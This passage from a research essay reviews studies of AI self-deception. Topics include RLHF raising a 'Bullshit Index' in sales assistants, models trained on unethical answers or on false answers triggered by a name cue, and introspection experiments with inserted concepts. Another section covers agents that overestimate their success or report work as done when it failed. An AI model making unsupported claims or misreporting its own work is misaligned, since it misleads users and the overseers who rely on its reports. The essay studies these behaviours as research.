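| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models' claims increased most where their estimates were low, whereas the estimates should have risen too if the models had come to believe what they were claiming. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

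This is good evidence against false belief, but the index alone cannot distinguish indifference from selective lying. Suppose a model knew which products had the feature, and claimed it for 97.8% of those that did and 67.9% of those that did not. With equal numbers of each, and counting every other answer as a denial, its index would be about 0.6, even though all its false claims would be lies. Its claims would be only weakly related to its beliefs because it would usually claim the feature whether or not it believed the product had it.

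The strongest support for indifference to truth comes from products whose listings omitted the feature the customer wanted. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the list did not give the screen type for two of the three options. Before RLHF, the Llama-2 assistant pointed this out. After RLHF, it said those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The model did not know whether either had an OLED screen, so it had no reason to believe this claim and no known fact to contradict.

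The estimate of belief is imperfect because it relies on multiple-choice answers, which are also just text the model writes. RLHF changed how these models talked to customers but may not have changed how they answered test questions. A model could view a product too favorably while selling it but realistically when answering a test question, much like the model that accepted and rejected the same law of gravity. A decision made during the sale, such as whether to recommend paying for a feature, would be better evidence of what the model believed at the time.

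### Training towards false answers

*Confidently Deceptive* describes two experiments on models that learned to give false or unethical answers. It distinguishes a model's reported belief in an answer from its commitment to defending it. The two kinds of training affected reported belief differently.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to copy the unethical answer to nearly 22,000 ethical dilemmas. They then tested it on new scenarios from two other benchmarks and examined the cases where a monitor judged its answers deceptive both before and after training. The model's commitment to these answers, meaning how firmly it stood behind them, rose by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its reported belief that they were true barely changed. The share of answers it was highly committed to rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on the other. The trained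 model still recognised 95% to 99% of its own deceptive answers when asked to classify them.

The other experiment used models that earlier researchers had trained to answer factual yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. When the cue was present, the average reported belief in false answers was 0.84 for one Gemma model and 0.87 for one Qwen model. The Qwen model's reported beliefs no longer helped distinguish its false answers from its correct ones. According to the paper, such models behave as though they believe what they were trained to say.

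A high rating could also be part of the reflex. The cue was in the prompt when the model rated its answer, and a model that has learned to reverse its answers may simply rate whatever it has just written as correct. Reported belief can therefore be low or high after training towards false outputs, and a high rating doesn't show that the model would rely on the false answer. The contrast does suggest that training on specific false facts is more likely to produce false beliefs than training that only changes which option a model prefers.

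### When statements about oneself change behaviour

A model can easily learn to say "I can handle this", but learning the phrase might also change what the model does. The closest evidence that it can is in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study builds on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief such as "I am incapable" influences what people notice, how they explain events, and whether they try.

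GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of each of six beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief. For each belief, the researchers trained a separate version of each of ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

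The researchers tested the trained versions on a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The main results cover five kinds of question that were not used in training, including what the person would do, what they would remember, and why the event happened. In all ten models, the versions chose the reply matching their trained belief more often than before training, with an average increase of 14 to 24 percentage points from a starting point of 16.7%. A general shift in mood does not explain this, because the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of choices among replies with the same positive or negative tone, and mood alone would produce 33%. The only exception was the "unlovable" versions, which moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

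The researchers then tested behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each figure below compares the version with the negative belief to the version with the opposite, positive belief.

| Beliefs compared | Behaviour | Effect of the negative belief |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable, capable | Answering "I don't know" to a factual question | 6.8 to 15.8 points more likely |
| Incapable, capable | Stopping after hearing that an answer was wrong | 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely |
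| Worthless, worthy | Stating a need of its own | 6.9 to 15.3 points less likely |
| Unlovable, lovable | Expecting bad treatment from others | Slightly more likely, with no clear link to this belief |

The "I don't know" result is the most informative because the two versions answered similar numbers of questions correctly when that option was unavailable. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version was between 2.7 and 5.6 times as likely to reply "I don't know". It had not simply copied the phrase, which appeared in only 4 of its 343 training replies. Training on remarks about late buses and similar events had made the model less likely to answer questions that it could answer correctly.

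This partly meets the test of belief, since the effect extended to decisions that the training sentences did not mention. But the researchers measured the probabilities of written replies, and the models never had to act on anything. The models may also have been playing a character, since describing the belief in a prompt, without any training, reproduced 14 of 16 behavioural effects. Yet the trained effects persisted after a change of role. The shift on the questionnaire kept 44% to 88% of its size when the researchers removed the original instructions or replaced them with those of a helpful assistant. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and on that definition the difference between a model's belief and its character's belief may be small.

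The trained beliefs failed the test of whether they were specific to the model itself. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about other people, they found that training had changed the models' judgements of others nearly as much as their judgements of themselves. A version trained to think itself incapable had apparently learned something closer to a gloomy view of people in general.

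The results also don't show that a model overrated itself. The behavioural figures compare "incapable" versions with "capable" ones, so most of the difference could come from excessive modesty in the "incapable" versions. To find a self-serving distortion, researchers would have to test whether the "capable" version answers "I don't know" less often than the original model on questions that both get wrong. They would also need to compare it with a version trained on emotionally neutral replies, because that training was enough to make models choose the "worthy" reply 14 to 24 points more often.

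Wu and colleagues trained their models to copy examples, without using approval. RLHF might have a similar effect if raters consistently prefer answers that sound capable. But a model in RLHF also learns from apologies, refusals and admissions of error, and in one of the Llama models the effect became less specific when the researchers mixed in reactions from other beliefs. A direct test would reward a model only for confident reports on its work, then measure how often it answers unrelated questions with "I don't know".

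## What a model can find out about itself

One of Mele's conditions for self-deception is that the evidence a person has points away from what she believes. When a coding agent says its program works, the relevant evidence is in the transcript. When a model says it never takes shortcuts, the transcript of one conversation may contain no relevant evidence, which would then have to come from the model's own network. A model that cannot draw on that evidence is only ignorant about itself, even if its mistake is flattering, because self-deception would require it to receive the evidence and mishandle it.

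### Access that outsiders lack

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same behavioural record would lack. People know that they are hungry without looking in a mirror, while everyone else has to go by their faces, their words or a measurement. Introspection here means a report about an internal state that is accurate because the state caused it.

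Researchers disagree about how strictly to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report need only reveal something about the model's workings and be based on its internal activity at the time. In the paper's best-known example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly stated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But anyone can guess the temperature from how wild the sentence is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

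Self-deception does not always require privileged access. Mele's scholar deceives himself about referees' reports that anyone could read, and an agent could misread its own transcript in the same way. Privileged access matters for claims that the public record does not cover, such as those about habits and motives.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Some of the best evidence for privileged access comes from asking models about answers they have not yet given. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their answers to a given prompt, such as the second letter, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o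 predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama 36.6% on GPT-4o.

The predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without telling it how its answers would change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

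Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and reads off the letter. This would explain why the models could not predict the tone of a film review or the name of a story's main character, since these depend on answers too long to work out in one step. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared on a question closer to self-deception, whether a model would change its answer under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama could predict this about itself to some extent, with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o reached 76.5% by learning from a record of Llama's behavior.

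In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict more varied behaviour. They looked for odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. Google's Gemma, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Models trained on such experiments became better at predicting which edits would change their own responses, including in a kind of test they had not been trained on. The researchers do not imply that the models used introspection or privileged access. A model could improve by learning only how such edits affect language models in general.

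A model's advantage in predicting itself can also come from similarity alone. GPT-4o may have failed because it differs from Llama in many ways, so a model nearly identical to Llama would be a fairer comparison. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this kind of comparison in a study of 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model's grammatical preferences show in the probabilities it gives to two nearly identical sentences, and it can also be asked which sentence is better. If it introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

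Song and colleagues found only weak correlations, never above 0.25. These depended on how similar two models were, and pairing a model with itself gave no extra benefit. The result is compatible with that of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models extensively in self-report, while Song and colleagues did no such training. A model may be able to learn access to short, simple outputs without having it by default. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

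### Noticing an inserted thought

Researchers can check a report about an internal state more directly if they create the state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models as they read a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted their average activity for other words. This left a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. A report counts as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

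1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because developers trained it to say so fails this test.
3. Internality: the influence runs inside the network, and the model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
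4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. An urge to say "bread" that simply comes out as the word "bread" is not enough.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and network depth. In 100 control trials with nothing inserted, none of the standard Claude models reported an inserted concept. Inserting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The fourth criterion has only indirect support, which is that the model had to report an unexpected thought before it mentioned the word.

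Failures were more common than successes. In one trial with "ocean" inserted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful reports may be partly made up, because the experiment provides no way to check a model's claim that a thought felt intrusive or unusually intense.

Another of Lindsey's experiments produced a false belief about the model's own intentions, or at least a false statement about them. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word, the model said it had meant the word. It seems to have consulted an incorrect record of its earlier state. The mistake was sincere, as far as anyone can tell, and it didn't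 serve the model's interests.

Models are better at noticing that something has happened than at identifying what it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen reported an inserted thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the most favourable depth, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any depth. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people detect that something is unusual and then make up an explanation.

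At many depths, Qwen was also as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that Qwen itself had, so some of the detection was not about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on depths where it was more likely to say so about itself. Even there, at one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands.

### Is it monitoring itself or noticing something odd?

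In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) separated them by adding a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its internal activity. When Llama 70B and Qwen 32B could answer only "inserted thought" or "nothing", they frequently called the strange prompt an inserted thought. When they could also answer that the prompt was the cause, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

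Singh and colleagues want evidence of second-order computation, in which the model represents a fact about its own representations. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but the rule would not monitor anything in the sense they mean.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, accept a weaker standard. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, even if the mechanism is a kind of anomaly detector. In a harder task, the model had to say which of ten words the researchers had tampered with, so a general sense that something was odd would not be enough. Three models located the change in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

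The task may still demand little insight, because an internal change leaves an obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and trained a probe to find it. The probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. A model that can report such a trace may not be able to report its reasons or habits.

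The weaker standard may be enough for self-deception. Mele's conditions require the believer to have contrary evidence, but not to represent its own representations. An agent with an internal signal that reliably meant "something is wrong with this code" would have relevant evidence even if the signal came from a crude alarm. It is harder to tell whether abilities found with inserted concepts extend to signals that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, reporting that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise within it. But it leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

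### When the question changes the answer

A model with access to its internal state may still give a poor measurement of it when asked for a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters through 100 conversations each. They built probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After every reply, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, in a side branch that did not affect the conversation.

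The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading at the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. The ratings therefore reflect the state the question produced more than the earlier state the researchers wanted to measure.

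The ratings did depend on internal activity, because pushing that activity toward a state usually changed the rating as expected. But they were not specific. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases, and it changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. This is a reason to be wary of an agent's ratings of confidence in its own work, but the evidence is indirect. The study dealt with mood-like states in fairly small models, and Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability predicted its choices well when the question was about the outside world.

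### What preference training adds and hides

Training on human approval could improve or impair what models can report about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, tested the open model OLMo at successive stages of its training. The base model and the version trained on sample exchanges both claimed to detect inserted thoughts whether or not there were any. False alarms fell to about zero only after preference training with DPO, and the model still correctly detected some inserted thoughts.

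The researchers then trained copies of the sample-exchange version in different ways to find out which part of DPO was responsible. The score is the true detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a model that cannot tell the difference scores zero.

| Training | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sample exchanges only (released version) | −11.5 |
| Further training on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
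| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The improvement seems to come from comparing a better answer with a worse one. Training on any single category of data produced some improvement, so the subject of the answers did not matter. Preference training can therefore make self-reports more accurate without rewarding any particular claim about the self. However, the improvement is specific to this yes-or-no question. Without any such training, the base model that Rubin and colleagues tested reached 89.6% on the task of locating an altered sentence.

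Later training also appears to teach models to deny what they could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's internal activity that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Training on examples that affirmed such states also raised true detections, which supports this explanation.

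Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar suppression by reading a Qwen model's provisional answer at each layer. They inserted a concept during an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking about it. A strong "yes" built up in the later layers and then faded in the last two or three. This late fading appeared in all three models tested. With a plain question, the insertion raised the Qwen model's probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could detect such a change, the insertion raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document made a Llama model less accurate, so such explanations don't help every model.

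Macar and colleagues traced the denial to a two-stage mechanism. Some features in the network act as gates that produce the answer "no" by default. Others respond to the inserted concept and switch the gates off. Zou and colleagues found something comparable in three model families, where one small group of components affects whether the model reports a change and another helps select the location. When they reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to report no change, even though the second group still carried the location.

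### Information that never reaches the report

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that are easy to confuse in these experiments. The first is information the system contains, which an outside examiner could recover from its internal states. The second is information the system uses to decide which conclusions to keep. The third is information available to its self-assessment, which affects its judgement of whether those decisions were justified.

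Rubin and colleagues found that a model can contain information it does not report. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probe found the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Rubin and colleagues report that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise found that probes could recover information about a change when the model's own reports were unreliable. Neither result shows that the model used the information for anything.

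Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to showing a gap between the preferences a model acts on and the ones it reports. They trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences. For example, it chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa based on price, noise and other features. The model saw only the right choices, not how much each feature mattered. Partway through training, the preferences it acted on correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its descriptions of them correlated at only 0.25 with its actual choices. With further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

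The researchers found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that this allowed the model's existing mechanisms for describing things in words to use them. Before that, the model acted on preferences it could not describe accurately, and it had not been rewarded for describing them inaccurately.

Agolli calls an agent "dissociated" when it uses a signal about the soundness of its reasoning that is unavailable to its self-assessment. Suppose a usually reliable reviewer objects to 1,000 of an agent's conclusions, of which 900 are unsound and 100 are sound. The agent keeps a conclusion only when an internal signal is present, which happens for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. If it gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one, it scores 50. It would score zero if it always deferred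 to the reviewer. Its self-assessment, which relies on other evidence, correctly classifies 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it rates 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps as unsound, including 57 that are sound. If the agent also gave up those 101, it would score only 37.

The agent in this example underrates its reasoning, but the same structure can also produce flattering errors. A coding agent might complete 70% of its tasks and have a signal that distinguishes success from failure. The signal affects what the agent does next, so it avoids building on broken code, but the signal does not reach the process that writes the report. If that process must choose between "done" and "not done" with no other information, it will be right most often by always writing "done", and every error will be in the agent's favour. If the agent completed only 30% of its tasks, the process would always write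 "not done", and every error would understate the agent's success.

The first agent's report is wrong because one part of the network lacks information that another part has. Nothing in the agent favours a pleasant conclusion. It would still look self-deceived to an observer, because it has an accurate representation that keeps its behaviour realistic and a rosier one that it presents to others, much as Pinker's definition requires. It could also look like a liar, because a probe would find the information that the code had failed. Asking the agent for probabilities would help to reveal the cause of the error, since it could answer "70%" every time and be perfectly calibrated.

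Agolli does not claim that any current system is dissociated in the full sense. Researchers have measured signals of whether an answer is correct, but a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. The gap that Atkinson and colleagues found also closed with more practice at the task, as it might if the cause were ignorance. If reward taught the reporting process to disregard a signal it could previously use, the resulting gap would be much closer to Mele's biased treatment of evidence. The learned denials that Macar and colleagues suspect are the nearest example so far, but they concern whether a model has thoughts and do not make its work or conduct look better.

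## Models' estimates of their own competence

Researchers can check a model's estimate of its chance of completing a task more easily than its report of an internal state, because they can let it try the task. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers at Anthropic had base models answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. They then trained the models to predict, from the question alone, what share of the answers would be right. The largest model's predictions separated new questions that it could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions also changed when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model's predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

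The predictions were less reliable for other kinds of task. The AUROC was 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.62 for school mathematics, and the models mostly underestimated themselves. When the researchers trained the largest model to make these predictions on four kinds of task instead of one, it went from underconfident to overconfident on mathematics. These models had not been trained on human approval, so a model can become overconfident without that training.

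A model could predict whether it can answer a question by judging how hard the question is for anyone. Researchers tested this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model's average prediction was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on questions that it alone could answer than on questions that only the other could answer. The predictions therefore reflected each model's own knowledge only slightly.

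### Deciding whether to accept a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models without training them to predict their own success. In the first of three experiments, they asked each model for its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt, and warned it that failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

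In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers. It could decline an offer or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result of each contract it accepted before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one. If the chance of success is $p$, accepting a contract earns an average of $2p-1$ dollars. A model that puts its chance at 70% when it is 50% expects to earn 40 cents per contract but on average earns nothing.

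All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers. Its profits rose because it had become more selective and its estimates were already good enough to make the accepted tasks better than average. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do had not improved.

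The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues could reproduce most of the decisions by assuming that a model accepted a task whenever its estimate was above a certain threshold. The models were risk-averse, so this threshold was usually above 50%, but they still took on too many tasks because their estimates were too high. This partly meets the test of belief, since the error led to choices that caused losses. But each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, and may have made the decision consistent with the probability. The evidence would be stronger if the estimates also predicted decisions made in separate conversations, as Smolin and Wilder found for questions about the outside world.

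The choice of tasks may also have made the models look worse at judging themselves. Barkan and colleagues drew half the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and half from 193 that every model had failed. A task that every model fails may have tests that require something its description leaves out. A model could estimate its own ability perfectly and still not predict that it would fail such a task.

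### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult tasks on real software, each requiring changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. The second agent could read the code but not run it, and made its estimate before the work began, partway through, or after seeing the finished code change.

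| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Three quarters through | After | After, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models judge it. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 after the work, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 before it. All three models did slightly worse with more information, although the differences were not statistically significant. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting. An agent that saw the finished patch thought the logic looked sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

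A fixed, flattering opinion of itself does not easily explain Claude's estimates. They averaged 64% before the work began, fell to 17% when it was three quarters done, and returned to 61% for the finished patch. The 17% was too low. Claude may have been responding to appearances, since half-finished work looks doubtful and a complete patch looks plausible. The drop did not indicate real trouble, because the estimates fell slightly more during attempts that succeeded than during attempts that failed.

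Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern in their third experiment, which used 499 software tasks and asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually completed, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Perhaps agents rate work more favorably while doing it than when reading a record of it. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and instructions, and Kaddour's agents were told to look for signs of confusion. In Barkan's experiment, models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

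Telling agents to look for bugs first lowered their average estimate that a patch was correct by 12 to 15 points. One reviewer gave a small patch that added a book identifier to a list an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates about as much for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). A simple statistical adjustment of its original estimates gave much better calibration. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, but with so few tasks this could have been chance.

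Ordinary reviewers noted a patch's strengths and rarely looked for faults, which resembles the one-sided search in Mele's account of self-deception. But the paper's sample instructions ask for a review of "the proposed patch" without saying who wrote it, so the reviewers may have been lenient without knowing they had a stake in the result.

### Why weaker models look more overconfident

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models with public weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. Each model estimated its chance of success after reading the task description and before taking any action.

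| Model | Success on easier set | Overconfidence on easier set | Success on harder set | Overconfidence on harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people to overrate themselves more the less competent they are. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the same pattern in six models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o was closer to accurate and on one measure appeared underconfident. For that measure, a model repeatedly chose which of two questions it was more confident about, and an algorithm turned the choices into scores between 0 and 1. These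 scores rank the questions but are not probabilities of being right, so a score below the success rate does not show underconfidence. The paper's main correlations are also hard to interpret because they relate performance to the gap between two measures of confidence, rather than to the gap between confidence and performance.

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of underconfidence. It asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects. All ten models with accuracy above 85% underestimated themselves, while seven of the eight weaker models overestimated themselves. Three Claude models' estimates were 15 to 23 points too low on average, while Qwen2.5-7B's were 25 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates were 68 points too low, which is so large an error that the model may have misunderstood the request.

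Regression to the mean can produce this whole pattern without any motive. Suppose every model's initial estimate of its success rate is 80%, and it moves that estimate only halfway to the true rate because it has limited information about itself. The formula used earlier for people's test scores then gives these estimates.

| Actual success | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 25 points too high |
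| 60% | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points too low |

In one *Blind Spots* task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance that they would succeed at setting up user authentication. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If both models based their estimates on how difficult the task looked in general, the weaker one would seem more overconfident.

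Regression does not explain why the starting expectation is 80% rather than 50%. Researchers tend to test models on tasks hard enough to make them fail, so a model whose expectations suit ordinary requests will be too optimistic about a benchmark. Approval training could also have raised the starting expectation, which would be a distortion of the kind Trivers's theory predicts. Either cause would produce the same pattern of errors.

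More training on similar tasks seems to help. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Its success rate was 13 percentage points higher than Qwen's on the easier set and 10 points higher on the harder set, yet the figures imply that it predicted slightly less success on both.

### Learning from unreliable feedback

A model could also form a false opinion of itself by believing its users. Yin and colleagues recorded 50 sessions of 50 questions each for every model, with a simulated user responding to each answer. The user might accept a wrong answer or leave unclear whether it was right. The researchers then showed the model the record of a session and asked it to estimate its accuracy in each subject.

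The record made most models' estimates of their accuracy worse, and only three of the 18 models improved. GPT-5.5's average error rose from about 14 points to 16, and GLM-5's rose from about 10 points to 43. When the researchers supplied the correct percentages, all 18 models repeated them exactly, so their difficulty was in working out the figures from incomplete and partly wrong feedback rather than in reporting them.

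Missing feedback caused more error than false feedback. Yin and colleagues counted approvals in each subject across all of a model's sessions, a simple method with an average error of 14.8 points. Correcting the false verdicts reduced this to 11.4 points, and adding the missing ones eliminated it. These figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they do not show whether uncritical users raised the models' estimates of their own competence. If users did approve of many wrong answers, though, a model that relied on their approval would overestimate its competence simply because it lacked accurate feedback.

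### Memorised problems and missed errors

Kale and Nadadur (2025) propose in *Mirage of Mastery* that models mistake remembering a solution for being able to work one out. They asked four older models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. A program then altered each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15%. When allowed to declare altered problems beyond their ability instead of answering them, the models did so for between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the problems.

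Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorised problems had inflated the models' confidence. This could happen if a model recognised the wording of a familiar problem without noticing that its memory would not help with the details. But the experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion. Replacing terms and numbers can make a sensible problem inconsistent, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand. Rejecting a problem is also a cautious response, and the rejection rates do not show whether the models could have solved the problems they rejected.

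There is better evidence that models miss errors in finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and asked it to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier set, random picks would have found a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found one 85% of the time. Qwen found one 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On a task where only one of the 32 attempts had succeeded, Qwen rated 31 as successes, even though it had given itself only an 18% chance beforehand.

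An agent that misses errors can avoid overconfidence if it knows how unreliable its checks are. Suppose 40 of 100 programs work, and an agent's checks find 15 of the 60 that don't. Of the 85 programs left, 40 work, so the agent should give each a 47% chance of working. If it wrongly thinks its checks catch 90% of faulty programs, it will expect to have missed only six and give each remaining program an 87% chance. An agent might overrate its checks because it has rarely learned about the faults it missed, or because training rewarded it for sounding sure after a check.

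### Does the optimism concern the model itself?

Researchers could test for self-specificity by asking a model to predict both its own success and an equally capable model's success on the same tasks. None of the studies described here included this comparison, though two came close.

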